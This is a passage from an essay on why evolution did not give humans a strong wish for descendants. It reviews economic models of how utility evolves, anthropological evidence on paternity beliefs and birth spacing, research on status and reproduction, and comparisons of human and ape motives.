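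She receives a signal about each probability and turns it into an estimate. The crucial restriction is that she uses the same rule for both signals, so she cannot trust good evidence more than bad. Success gives her a utility of 1 and failure gives her 0. Accepting gives her an extra utility *y* whatever the outcome, so *y* represents a drive. She accepts if *y* plus her estimate of *p* is greater than her estimate of *q*.

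According to Proposition 1 of the paper, *y* is at its best value when the true values of *p* and *q* are equal on average over the occasions when she is exactly undecided, meaning that her estimate of *q* exceeds her estimate of *p* by *y*. This is because a small change in *y* alters only the close calls. If accepting is usually the better choice in them, a slightly larger *y* brings more successes, and if refusing is usually better, a slightly smaller *y* does. Selection could therefore reach the best value through small changes in how much people like steak.

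Therefore, *y* should be zero only if two options she judges equal are, on average, equally good. This is true if her two signals are equally reliable. If they are not, Samuelson and Swinkels show that it would be true only by coincidence.

The best reward for an act therefore depends on her errors in close decisions, which can differ from her errors in general. Suppose the true advantage of accepting is 0.1 plus half her estimate. When she estimates an advantage of 0.4, the true advantage is 0.3, so she overrates the option. But when she estimates a disadvantage of 0.1, accepting is better by 0.05, and she would wrongly refuse. A reward of 0.2 for accepting corrects this, even if she overrates the option most of the time.

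The reward has to be larger if her estimates carry less information. If the true advantage were 0.1 plus only a twentieth of her estimate, the best reward would be 2, which no estimate could outweigh, so she would always accept. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking works like this. People have some control over it, but they cannot keep from blinking for more than a few seconds, presumably because our ancestors rarely had good reason to.

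### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the person sees it exactly. Refusing always has a one-in-three chance of success, but her signal about refusing is a random number between 0 and 1, which she takes at face value.

With no added reward, she accepts whenever *p* is larger than the random number, so she accepts with probability *p*. Accepting rather than refusing changes her chance of success by *p* − 1/3. The average of *p*(*p* − 1/3) over all values of *p* is 1/3 − 1/6, or 1/6. Adding this to the 1/3 she would get by always refusing gives a success rate of 0.500.

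The proposition gives the best reward. When she is undecided, the random number is *y* larger than *p*. The random number cannot be more than 1, so *p* must lie between 0 and 1 − *y*, with an average of (1 − *y*)/2. Setting this average equal to 1/3, the true chance of success from refusing, gives *y* = 1/3.

With that reward she accepts whenever the random number is below *p* + 1/3. If *p* is at least 2/3, she always accepts, which adds 1/6 to her success rate. If *p* is lower, she accepts with probability *p* + 1/3, and integrating (*p* + 1/3)(*p* − 1/3) over this range adds 2/81. Her total success rate is 1/3 + 1/6 + 2/81, or about 0.525. Someone who knew the truth about refusing would accept only when *p* was above 1/3, and would succeed with probability 1/3 + 2/9, or about 0.556.

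The reward therefore recovers four ninths of what she loses through ignorance, by replacing some wrong refusals with wrong acceptances. Without it, she wrongly refuses on about 22 occasions in 100 and wrongly accepts on 6. With it, she wrongly refuses on 6 and wrongly accepts on 17, so she looks greedy to an observer.

A cleverer way of reading the signals would not remove the need for a reward. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that some rules would make *y* = 0 best in this example. But if the person also faced situations where refusing succeeded at other rates, such a rule would go wrong in them.

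In another example, Samuelson and Swinkels compare two options that succeed equally often on average. The first might be a hunting trip, with a chance of success that varies from 1/8 to 1, and the second might be eating a steak that is already there, with a chance that varies only from 3/8 to 3/4. The person sees both chances exactly, but this information matters more for the hunt, because its chance varies more. The best added reward is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak. They use this to explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. They similarly argue that if people enjoy sex for its own sake, this suggests people were better at working out how to get it than what it was good for.

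### Lasting facts and local facts

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that people misread their evidence. They describe selection among people with different inherited wants as if nature were an employer and the individual an employee. Over many generations, selection can build wants that reflect lasting facts, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy, but only the individual can see local facts, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

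People would do best by wanting only offspring if they were born knowing the lasting facts, which Rayo and Robson think is unrealistic. For example, people seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, but nobody is born knowing that compatibility is good for children. Selection might instead have attached a reward to the right act in every possible local situation, but the list of situations would be immense, and people would be automatons with no use for reasoning.

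The remaining possibility is that people reason about local facts while their wants reflect the lasting ones. The paper's main theorem states that a simple utility function then leads to the best possible choice in every case:

*U* = offspring + *α*(*x*, *s*)

Here *x* is what the person does, *s* is the lasting facts, and *α* is an added reward or penalty that depends on both. A person who knows only the local facts may think a little more or less of something would bring her more children. *α* is chosen to cancel that error exactly at the right choice. The proof assumes, among other things, that each activity has diminishing returns and that better conditions make more of it worthwhile.

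Suppose a person is uncertain how much fat to store before the dry season, and her fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount. The record of past generations suggests 10 units, while her own observations suggest 6. If the ancestral record deserves three quarters of the weight, the best choice is 9. She has no access to that record, but she will reach the same answer if a penalty of three times the squared distance from 10 is added to her expected loss. At 9 units, she expects to lose 9 points because she is three units from her own estimate, and the penalty adds 3, for a total of 12. At 8 or 10 units, the total is 16.

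The added term should be stronger where the ancestral record is a better guide than the individual's own judgment. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because she has to cross so many. There are few good reasons to approach a bear, so inherited fear can be enough to keep her away, but she often has good reason to cross a river, and whether to cross a particular one depends on what she sees there.

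Since this arrangement already produces the best choice available, Rayo and Robson conclude that hunter-gatherers would have faced "no selection pressure for modification". Another design might have done equally well, and they suggest that the human one may be a harmless accident of history. This is the most direct statement of the view that drives already served fitness well enough. Rayo and Robson revised the paper in April 2014, but it seems to have remained a working paper, so it has probably had less scrutiny than a journal article usually gets.

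### Too few children to learn from

Arthur Robson had earlier given a different reason, about learning rather than deciding, in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). People in foraging societies have to find out which foods and places suit them. Robson argues that they have too few children to learn this from the number that follow each choice, because luck hides the choice's effect. A taste for the right foods avoids the problem because it reflects the experience of a great many ancestors.

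Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Someone tries each once and then commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so she settles on A two thirds of the time and on B one third. A person born preferring A always chooses it, so she averages 1.67 children per choice from then on, against 1.56 for the experimenter.

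More trials help little. With five trials of each option, which would mean having about fifteen children, the experimenter would still choose B about 14% of the time.

People can't learn about some dangers from experience because the first warning is fatal. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. They imagine a swamp in which a poisonous snake kills one visitor in 1,000 and the rest notice nothing. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and will keep crossing it until she dies. They also imagine a mushroom that kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who is wrong about it will probably survive and learn from the mistake. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes.

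These arguments apply most strongly to a creature that learns only from its own births. People can also learn from their neighbours. If a band could pool twenty trials of each option in the example above, it would choose the worse one less than 2% of the time. Real bands would do less well, since women differ in health and luck, and the results take years to come in. Robson's argument shows why a person needs the taste of food as a guide to what leads to children, but she could have that guide and still want the children.

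### The criticism by Korb and Brumley

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the core of what they call the gap theory, that rewards fill the gap between what people predict and what is true. They reject a second claim, which they attribute to the economists, that the strength of a reward has nothing to do with how much the act contributes to fitness. People might systematically underestimate the value of good acts and overestimate the value of bad ones. Good acts would then need positive rewards and bad acts negative ones, and sex would be fun because it contributes to fitness, as people commonly suppose.

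The point is fair, but Samuelson and Swinkels had not really denied it. They expected acts with a large average value to carry large rewards, and said it was no surprise that people have strong urges to flee dangerous animals. The criticism applies better to Rayo and Robson, who wrote in their revised abstract that the strength of a preference depends on how little the individual knows about an outcome's significance.

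Korb and Brumley tested their claim in a simulation that started with 40 agents on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent chose between two acts, and a successful act placed a slightly mutated copy of the agent on a neighbouring square. Rewards for one act correlated positively with numbers of offspring when the agents underestimated that act, and negatively when they overestimated it. Both correlations were only about 0.01 in size, so each accounts for roughly a ten-thousandth of the variation. The results show that the theory allows either pattern, but they do not show which one holds in nature.

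A second set of runs varied the order in which rewards and prediction began to evolve. The agents in these runs at first underestimated the act. The reward averaged 0.63 when both evolved from the start, 0.84 when prediction began 150 steps later, and 0.40 when the reward began 150 steps later. Korb and Brumley think this supports their view that animals had feelings before they could predict, and that rewards established early tend to persist. They acknowledge that their account of that prehistory is speculative.

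They also object that the original model leaves out memory and counts only an individual's own offspring, not effects on relatives. Memory would improve a person's estimates and narrow the gap but not close it. Counting relatives would change what success means but not the reasoning. More important here, their simulation keeps the original model's assumption that every agent values reproduction at exactly 1, so a mutation could change the reward for an act but not the wish to reproduce.

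### The missing wish for descendants

All of these models assume a person who wants to reproduce and explain why she should want other things too. Humans present the opposite problem, since they want the other things but have no strong wish for descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels even note that giving reproductive success a utility of zero or less is "strictly maladaptive". The best design in their example has a utility of 1 for success and 1/3 for eating, so the wish to reproduce is three times as strong as the drive to eat.

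Rayo and Robson's claim that foragers faced no pressure to change has the same limitation. The people in their theorem want offspring and have other rewards as well, so it does not show that people with the rewards alone would have done equally well. Robson compares a utility function to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions because it could not look ahead to the end of the game. But a chess program also recognises checkmate, and it will give up a queen when its search finds a forced checkmate.

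Samuelson and Swinkels's example shows how much worse a person might do without the wish. Someone with the drive but not the wish never has a reason to refuse, so she always accepts and succeeds half the time. The table compares her with three others as the chance of success from refusing varies.

| Chance of success if she refuses | Drive only | Wish only | Best mixture | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
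| 1/6 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.503 | 0.514 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

When refusing is usually a bad idea, the drive alone is nearly as good as the best mixture, and adding the wish raises success by only about 0.6%. The wish adds about 5% when refusing succeeds a third of the time, and 17% when the two options are equally good on average, in which case the drive is useless. In this invented example, a single decision determines success, so these percentages are not estimates for real people. But they show that the models can support the view that drives served well enough, provided that following the drives was nearly always the better choice.

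The same is true in Rayo and Robson's example. If the ancestral record should get three quarters of the weight, a person who followed only her inherited reward would have an average squared error a third larger than someone who combined both sources. If it should get 99%, her error would be only 1% larger, while a planner without the reward would have an error a hundred times that of someone who combined both. Rayo and Robson note that as the ancestral record's share approaches 100%, the best utility function gives offspring no weight.

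Real drives probably also do better than the table suggests, because there are many of them and they respond to local facts. A hungry woman who sees a rival guarding food is also afraid of him, and more afraid if he is large and close. Her fear carries much the same information as an estimate of *p*, so she can leave the food alone when that is wise, without thinking about her descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels usually describe success as survival, which fear, pain and hunger already promote. Rayo and Robson add that their formula is only one way to write the best utility function. Offspring depend on what the person does and on the state of the world, so a function of those two things could lead to the same choices without including offspring.

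This reply seems right for most of ancestral life, and it changes what the models explain. They require only that some part of a person's motivation respond to consequences. A wish for descendants would do this, but so might fear combined with love of one's children. The two would lead to different behaviour only when the familiar cues no longer predicted actual descendants. Sperm donation is such a case, and few men donate, so either the weight on offspring as such is very small or the formula describes people's ancestral choices but not what they want.

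A weak wish for success might also have given no advantage. Suppose that, in the example where refusing succeeds a third of the time, everyone begins with the drive alone and mutations then add a wish for success. Until the wish is stronger than the drive, it never changes a decision, because no estimate is bad enough to make her refuse. Her success rate stays at 0.500, so selection would not favour the first small steps towards a stronger wish. The rate is 0.512 when the wish is one and a half times as strong as the drive, and 0.525 when it is three times as strong. If the wish is much stronger still, the rate falls back towards 0.500, because she then relies almost entirely on her own poor estimates.

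That flat stretch comes largely from having a single drive that always pushes the same way. When hunger and fear are almost evenly matched, even a faint wish for descendants could tip the balance, which would be useful if it did so in the right direction more often than not. A forager's wish could do that only if she knew something about her children's prospects that her hunger, fear and affection did not already reflect.

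## What ancestral people knew about reproduction and whether wanting descendants would have paid

A wish for descendants could have improved a forager's decisions only as far as she understood where descendants come from. A woman knows which babies she bore and can see that a child without milk grows thin, so she could want grandchildren through her daughters without knowing that sex leads to birth. But a man cannot tell which children descend from him unless he knows this and has some idea who slept with whom.

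### Why the link between sex and birth is hard to see

Most acts of sex do not lead to pregnancy. Allen Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2001 that sex on a random day has about a 3% chance of causing pregnancy, based on women in North Carolina who were trying to conceive. The chance is lower for foragers, who spend much of their adult lives pregnant or nursing. A woman who has sex twice a week and gives birth every four years has sex more than 400 times per baby. The signs of pregnancy appear weeks or months after the act that caused it, and she has usually had sex many more times by then. She also has few people to compare herself with, because almost every adult in a band has sex and many girls begin some years before they are fertile.

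The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come From* that other animals never connect sex with birth. Making that connection takes an ability to reason about unseen causes, a sense of time that spans a pregnancy and, unless each individual works it out alone, a language to pass it on. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli trained chimpanzees to sort objects by how hard they were to lift, but the chimpanzees did no better than chance when they had to sort without lifting first. Apes save tools for a few days at most, whereas their pregnancies last about eight months. Dunsworth admits that nobody has tested directly whether animals understand reproduction, and that failing to find abstract reasoning in apes does not prove they lack it.

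Animals can nonetheless behave as if they understood reproduction. Male chimpanzees are less likely to kill infants whose mothers they have mated with, which protects their own young. Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan, in a 2017 essay that *I think I know where babies come from, therefore I am human* (2018) quotes at length, suggest that mating makes the male friendlier to the female. That friendliness partly substitutes for knowledge of paternity.

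Nobody knows when hominins worked out that sex leads to babies. Dunsworth sets out to answer that question in *The Baby Makers*, according to Mohrbooks' rights listing for the book. If the discovery needed language, it is unlikely to be much older than symbolic behaviour. People in nearly every society that anthropologists have studied believe sex plays some part in making babies. The idea may therefore have left Africa with the ancestors of people now living elsewhere, but separate groups could also have discovered it independently.

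### Spirits and multiple fathers

The best-known possible exception is the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where Bronislaw Malinowski did fieldwork during the First World War. According to Sacred Texts' introduction to his monograph on the subject, the islanders attributed pregnancy to spirits of the dead, which return and enter women who bathe in the lagoon. In a book on marriage, the philosopher Bertrand Russell gives two examples from Malinowski's evidence (*ラッセル『結婚論』第二章「母系社会」n.4*). A man who came home after a year or more at sea to find a new baby was delighted, and could not see what Europeans were hinting at. Owners of a superior breed of pig castrated all the males without expecting the breed to suffer. The islanders did accept that virgins cannot conceive, but they thought this was because a virgin's body is closed to the spirits.

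The anthropologist Edmund Leach disputed this picture in 1967. He thought that some of the people who denied a father's role did not believe the denial but were stating a doctrine, as Christians do with the virgin birth. Melford Spiro replied that Christians regard the virgin birth as a miracle, which makes sense only to people who know how ordinary births come about. Hiatt (1996) describes the dispute as unresolved. Delaney argues that beliefs about procreation fit each people's wider beliefs about the cosmos, so simply testing for knowledge or ignorance misses much of their meaning. Mark Mosko later gathered new material at the Trobriand village of Omarakana. In *Malinowski's magical puzzles*, he concludes that for the islanders the power of a spell is the power of spirits, which they ask to bring about conception. Edward (2022), in *The virgin birth debate*, adds that denying paternity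 can have practical value.

Whether Malinowski or Leach was right matters little to the question of whether wanting descendants would have helped people reproduce. If Malinowski was right, people kept having children even though the men had no idea that they fathered them. If Leach was right, the men knew, and it made little visible difference to how they treated the children in their houses.

At the other extreme are the Aka, foragers of the Central African rainforest. According to *Why Have Sex?*, they have sex to make babies and seem to know of no other reason. They also believe semen nourishes a growing foetus. As far as anyone knows this is wrong, but the belief may be useful to people who need many children.

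Many peoples of lowland South America have a related belief that a foetus builds up from the semen of every man who sleeps with the mother, so a child can have several fathers. Anthropologists call this partible paternity. *Evolutionary history of partible paternity in lowland South America* (Walker, Flinn and Hill, 2010) describes how such societies formally recognise these co-fathers, who contribute to the child's care. *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil* counts 61 societies in Greater Amazonia with this belief and 24 that believe a child has one father.

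The belief that a child can have more than one biological father is false, but it can still help people leave descendants. Knight, in *Review of P. Valentine, Cultures of Multiple Fathers*, reports a study of 114 Barí women in Venezuela who had had 916 pregnancies. Children regarded as having two fathers were significantly more likely to reach the age of 15. In 1998, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues put the figures at 80% for these children and 64% for the others. The extra father's gifts of fish and meat may explain the difference, though healthier or better-connected women may also have attracted more lovers.

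A Barí man who wanted descendants above all would have benefited less than the mother from the belief that a child can have two fathers, since at most one of the two men was the biological father. How people act on a wish for descendants therefore depends on local beliefs about paternity. Similarly, in a model by Mesoudi and Laland (2007), populations with different paternity beliefs came under different selection on genetically influenced mating behaviour, especially where women outnumbered men. Selection might likewise have favoured a gene for wanting descendants in one population but not in a neighbouring one.

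### Birth spacing

The relevant gain is what wanting descendants adds for someone who already has the usual drives and knows what her neighbours know. For example, if a mother learns that a new pregnancy would starve her toddler, her love for the toddler is reason enough to avoid one. The knowledge helps her, but wanting descendants adds nothing here.

Birth spacing is the decision researchers have studied most closely. Shorter intervals lead to more births but also more child deaths, so an intermediate interval leaves the most survivors. Among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, a mother carries her small children as well as the food she gathers, which makes short intervals exhausting. In 1986 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated from Nancy Howell's records that births about four years apart would leave a !Kung woman with the most surviving children, and four years was also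 the most common interval.

The women did not need to plan the spacing of births, because nursing produced much of it. Konner (2016) found that !Kung infants nursed about four times an hour, for a total of less than eight minutes. Mothers typically weaned a child at three or four, during the next pregnancy, so the pregnancy usually ended the nursing. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, quotes a !Kung saying that a woman who gives birth like an animal, one baby after another, has a permanent backache. Backache is a cue that accompanies the load that makes close births disadvantageous. He also quotes advice that women of the Ache, foragers of the Paraguayan forest, remembered hearing, "You must feed the older one." The advice appeals to the needs of a child already at the breast.

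The match between !Kung birth spacing and the calculation is uncertain. Henry Harpending criticised the analysis and argued that infections which spread when more herders arrived in the 1950s had held down !Kung population growth. If so, disease may explain some of the long intervals. The Ache did not fit the calculation. Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell report in *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history* that Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado also found higher child mortality after short intervals among the Ache, but the effect was much too weak to make the observed spacing the best one. Ache women averaged about eight births, against roughly five for the !Kung, and by this calculation they should have had them even closer together.

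Taken at face value, the Ache result means that a woman who planned for descendants could have gained a great deal. Hill and Hurtado suspected drawbacks that they had not measured. Help from relatives may also hide the harm of having too many children too fast, since a grandmother gains more by helping the daughter who has done so. Or the Ache may have been living through a period of plenty. Hill and Hurtado could not settle which explanation was right, even with years of interviews covering a whole population, so a woman in the forest with only a handful of her own births to go on is unlikely to have found the best interval by thinking about it.

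However, a mother's body may not space births in quite the way that would leave her the most descendants. *Interbirth intervals* (Haig 2014) uses simple models to show that infants' genes generally favour longer intervals between births than their mothers' genes do. An infant that nurses often may therefore delay the next birth for longer than is best for its mother's reproduction, and a mother who wanted descendants could wean it a little sooner.

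An invented example illustrates how much such corrections might add. Suppose a woman has 20 years in which to bear children. If she gives birth every four years, she has five children and raises three. She has nearly seven with births every three years and four with births every five years, but in both cases she raises 2.8 on average. An error of a year therefore reduces the number she raises by about 7%. Near the best interval, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so it is less than 2% for an error of six months and less than half of 1% for three months. If nursing already brought women within a few months of the best interval, planning could have added little.

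### Infanticide and abortion

Infanticide looks more like planning. Howell recorded it in about 1% of !Kung births, and mothers said they did it to protect the children they already had, or to avoid raising a baby who was almost certain to die. But it does not require knowing what causes pregnancy. Neither does abortion, which George Devereux found practically everywhere in his 1955 survey of some 400 pre-industrial societies, although the methods were often dangerous to the woman.

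These choices do match what a wish for descendants would favor. But a mother who kills a newborn to save a two-year-old has known the older child for two years and the newborn for an hour, so attachment alone would often lead to the same choice. The two motives favor different children when the baby would probably have lived and the older child is sickly. Such cases must be a small fraction of these choices, which themselves arise in only about one birth in a hundred.

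### Care of kin

Older women among the Hadza, foragers of northern Tanzania, gather as efficiently as younger ones and work slightly longer hours. Blurton Jones and colleagues report that when a mother is nursing a new baby, the growth of her weaned children correlates with their grandmother's hours of work and not with her own. A grandmother would therefore benefit from choosing carefully which daughter to live with. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, thinks that grandmothers may already live wherever their help most raises their own fitness. Worry about a struggling daughter would lead them to do so.

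Men had more to gain, because they can be wrong about which children are theirs. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* describes this as a conundrum in societies where men invest heavily in children and women often have more than one partner. Brooke Scelza and colleagues reported in 2020 that among Himba herders in Namibia, 48% of children had a biological father other than the mother's husband, and that both spouses were very good at identifying these children. So men can know which children are theirs, but a man who acted on this by feeding only his own might lose his wife, her relatives' goodwill and his standing, so the net gain is hard to guess.

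### The pursuit of status

People want the good opinion of their neighbours for its own sake, and researchers have measured how closely men's status is related to their reproduction. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies relating physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence to numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19, so status accounts for less than 4% of the differences in reproductive success between men. For foragers alone it was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.32. Among males of other primate species, rank correlated at 0.80 with mating success, which is a looser measure than surviving offspring.

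Status helped mainly through mating and births. It was associated with lower child mortality only in polygynous societies, where men could have several wives, and the association was weak (a correlation of −0.08). Status could also bring only a limited number of wives. Of 25 foraging societies in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, only two treated polygyny as the norm, and ten expected monogamy. Among the Aka, who are mildly polygynous, *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* finds no significant difference between men and women in the variance of their number of children.

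A correlation of 0.19 leaves room for improvement, because men with the same drive for status evidently differ widely in how many children it brings them. Warriors had more surviving children than other men among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, but not among the Waorani. A man who wanted descendants might have fought in the first society and stayed at home in the second, provided he could tell where fighting led to more children. Ordinary motives already adjust somewhat to circumstances. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite studies finding that Hadza men brought in more of the foods that people share less widely when they had a newborn in camp, and that Tsimane' men in Bolivia had fewer affairs as their dependants increased.

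Suppose forager men average three surviving children, with a standard deviation of two. If the correlation between status and surviving children is entirely causal, a man whose status rises by one standard deviation has 0.38 more children, an increase of about 13%. If wanting descendants raised the kind of status that leads to more children by a tenth of a standard deviation, he would have about 1.3% more. A gene for this desire would be in women half the time, so if women gained nothing through status, its average advantage would be about 0.6%.

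### What the wish would have cost

Like the planner who withheld her first milk, anyone who acts on a wish for descendants can be misled by local beliefs. If Malinowski's account is right, a Trobriand woman who wanted grandchildren would have had reason, by local belief, to send her daughter to bathe in the lagoon and to pay for spells. False beliefs sometimes help, as among the Barí, but not reliably enough for selection to depend on them.

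People can also get their beliefs about reproduction from others whose interests differ from their own. It is hard to persuade a woman that bitter roots taste sweet, but her mother-in-law can tell her that close births make strong children. The mother-in-law shares genes with the children but not with her, and close births would wear her out. A Barí woman who names a second father for her child gets food from him. A war leader could tell parents that their line will die out unless their sons fight. People with ordinary drives can be manipulated too, and Dunsworth and Buchanan list celibacy, suicide bombing and war among the things culture persuades people to do. A person who wanted only descendants would at least reject celibacy, but she would be much easier to mislead with a false story about her grandchildren.

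### How large the gain could have been

The table gives rough estimates of the effect of adding a fully developed wish for descendants to the ordinary drives of someone who raises three of five children. The assumptions are fairly generous guesses.

| Decision | Assumed improvement | Gain in surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| Birth spacing | Typical error falls from six months to four | 0.9% |
| Infanticide and abortion | A better choice at one birth in 100, worth a quarter of a child each time | 0.4% |
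| Care of kin | Help that accounts for a tenth of child survival becomes 3% more effective | 0.3% |
| Status | Men gain a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.6% |

Together these gains come to about 2%, but even small losses could offset them. If false beliefs or manipulation led to the loss of one extra child for every fifteen people who wanted descendants, the whole gain would vanish. A reasonable range for the net advantage is therefore slightly below zero to about 2%, and the lower half seems more likely. If Ache women really could have raised many more children by having them faster, the top of the range is too low. Early mutations would have produced only a weak wish for descendants and given a fraction of the full advantage, or none.

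At the low end, wanting descendants would have brought no fitness gain, which is enough to explain why people do not mainly want them. Selection would not have favored the wish, and might have removed it, even with ample time and an easy way for genes to attach reward to the idea. The other three explanations might still be true, but they would not be needed.

In between, the shortage of time starts to matter. A single variant with a 0.2% advantage that appeared 100,000 years ago would now account for only about one in thirteen copies of the gene.

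With a 2% advantage, a variant that escaped early loss could have replaced its rival in about 1,000 generations, so neither slow spread nor the lack of a gain would explain why selection did not produce a desire for descendants. Lack of time could be the explanation only if the change needed several mutations that were useless separately. The main explanation would then be the difficulty of aiming genes at a learned idea, which could be why such mutations hardly ever arose. Lock-in would help explain the absence only if adding a new goal disrupted the old drives, and the evolution of attachment to infants is evidence against that.

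## How far selection has changed human motives

All four explanations assume that human drives stayed much the same while hominins became more intelligent. The main way to check this is to compare people with chimpanzees and bonobos, whose ancestors split from ours perhaps seven million years ago. Motives that people share with these apes probably predate the split, and motives that only people have probably arose after it. The comparison is rough, because the apes have changed too and people may learn some of what looks inborn. Still, several human motives seem to be new or much stronger than in apes. They matter to the puzzle mainly if one of them ties motivation to a learned idea, a far harder change than strengthening a drive or giving it a new cue.

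### Prestige, norms and reputation

Chimpanzees gain rank mainly through threats, fights and alliances. People do this too, but they also defer willingly to a good hunter, healer or musician who could not hurt them. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that this deference began with learning. Selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Learning a skill takes time close to an expert, so selection then favoured learners who flattered experts to stay near them. Experts received favours from their admirers, which would have made admiration worth wanting.

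Chimpanzees show part of the human tendency to copy and defer to skilled individuals. In 2010, Victoria Horner and colleagues let chimpanzees watch two females from their own group trade tokens for food, each using a different container. Most copied the older, higher-ranking female, who had also done well in earlier experiments. But nobody has clearly shown that apes defer to a skilled but harmless individual the way people defer to a famous violinist. The human wish for admiration looks like the old drive for rank responding to new cues, such as attention, praise and imitation.

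Children also care when someone breaks a rule, even if it does not affect them. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues taught two- and three-year-olds a simple invented game and then had a puppet play it differently. Many of the three-year-olds protested and told the puppet how to play it properly. Chimpanzees seem to protest only on their own behalf. Katrin Riedl and colleagues reported in 2012 that dominant chimpanzees punished a thief who took their own food but not one who took another chimpanzee's. In the same year, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that five-year-olds stole less and shared more when another child was watching, while chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate could see them.

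Adults have been correcting a three-year-old all her life, so these experiments cannot show how much of the concern is inborn. They do suggest that people respond strongly to disapproval. A child who wants approval will also come to want whatever her neighbours approve of, whether that is skill at archery or avoiding pork. The learned motive can even be stronger than hunger, since a devout adult may refuse forbidden food when she is hungry and alone. But the idea she acts on comes from her group and may have nothing to do with leaving descendants.

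### Helping and long care

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 18-month-olds help strangers without being asked or rewarded. In their experiments, an adult dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or bumped into a cupboard door with his arms full. Of 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They helped much less when the adult had thrown the object down on purpose, so they were responding to what he was trying to do. An intention is a subtler cue than a cry or a taste because it has to be inferred.

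Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched objects that an adult could not reach, but they did not help reliably with the other problems. In later experiments, chimpanzees opened a door so that another could reach food. The two species therefore seem to differ only in degree. Sceptics add that parents teach helping earlier than the experiments suggest. Audun Dahl and colleagues found in 2017 that encouragement and praise made infants just over a year old more likely to help. Human helping is probably a stronger version of an older motive, perhaps triggered by some new cues.

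Selection has most clearly strengthened the drive to care for the young. A chimpanzee mother nurses her infant for four or five years, after which it finds most of its own food. In the foraging societies that Hillard Kaplan and colleagues compared in 2000, children ate more than they produced until their late teens. Fathers and grandmothers supply much of the difference. Chimpanzee fathers do little for their young, and few wild females live long after their last birth. In 2023, Brian Wood and colleagues described an exception at Ngogo in Uganda, where females spend about a fifth of their adult lives past childbearing but do not seem to help raise grandchildren.

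Bonobo mothers help their sons to reproduce by leading them to fertile females and chasing off rivals. Martin Surbeck and colleagues found in 2019 that a male whose mother lived in his group was about three times as likely to father young. A planner who wanted grandchildren would behave the same way, but a bonobo presumably has no idea of a grandchild, and attachment to a grown son is enough to explain her behaviour.

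### Longing for a baby

The wish to have a child sounds much closer to wanting descendants. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch interviewed women who described it as "a painful longing in my whole being", and she told Salon (2012) that it appears to be strongest in the late twenties. In a survey of 1,560 Finns described in Econlib's *Baby Fever* (2010), more than two thirds of women in their twenties said they had felt a strong wish to have their own child, compared with fewer than half of men that age. The psychologist Gary Brase told Live Science that the wish becomes less frequent in women as they get older and have children, but tends to become more frequent in men with age.

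*Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* (Brase and Brase, 2012) describes three theories of the longing for a baby. It might be nothing more than the sex drive and maternal feeling, it might be a product of culture, or it might be an adaptation for timing births. The situations that set off the longing give some support to the last theory. *Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch, 2026) reports that about one Finn in seven first felt it when they fell in love or settled into a relationship, and about as many when a friend or relative had a baby. In an American experiment, young adults who looked at happy pictures of parents and children reported a stronger longing than those who had not. The pictures seem to have worked largely by arousing empathy.

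Rotkirch thinks that young women in particular evolved to be sensitive to signs that it is a good or bad time to have a child, including how much support they can expect from relatives. A woman could respond to such cues without thinking about her lineage. The longing for a child may also not be unique to humans. In 2010 Sonya Kahlenberg and Richard Wrangham reported that young chimpanzees in Uganda sometimes carry sticks and take them into their nests, somewhat like children playing with dolls. Females did this more than males, and none did it after becoming mothers.

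### How near these motives come to wanting descendants

Many people want more than a baby to raise. Couples who have fertility treatment could adopt or use a donor's egg or sperm, but most first try hard to have a child of their own. Saskia Hendriks and colleagues surveyed infertile patients in the Netherlands and reported in 2017 that nearly all preferred a child genetically related to both partners. The learned idea that such a child comes from them evidently affects what they want.

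Sceptics can reply that genetic parenthood has other attractions. The child may look like its parents, nobody else can claim it, and relatives accept it without question. Most couples also stop treatment after one or two children, even if they could afford more. They want a family of their own rather than as many descendants as possible.

People have wanted heirs intensely, but the heirs did not need to be descendants. Roman nobles without sons adopted grown men to carry on the family name, and the emperor Augustus adopted his stepson Tiberius, who was then in his forties. Henry VIII of England had a healthy illegitimate son but still broke with the Roman Church to get a legitimate one. These men cared about law, property and reputation as well as ancestry. The desire for an heir can be abstract and very strong, but it follows the local definition of an heir, which a society can change without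 any genetic change.

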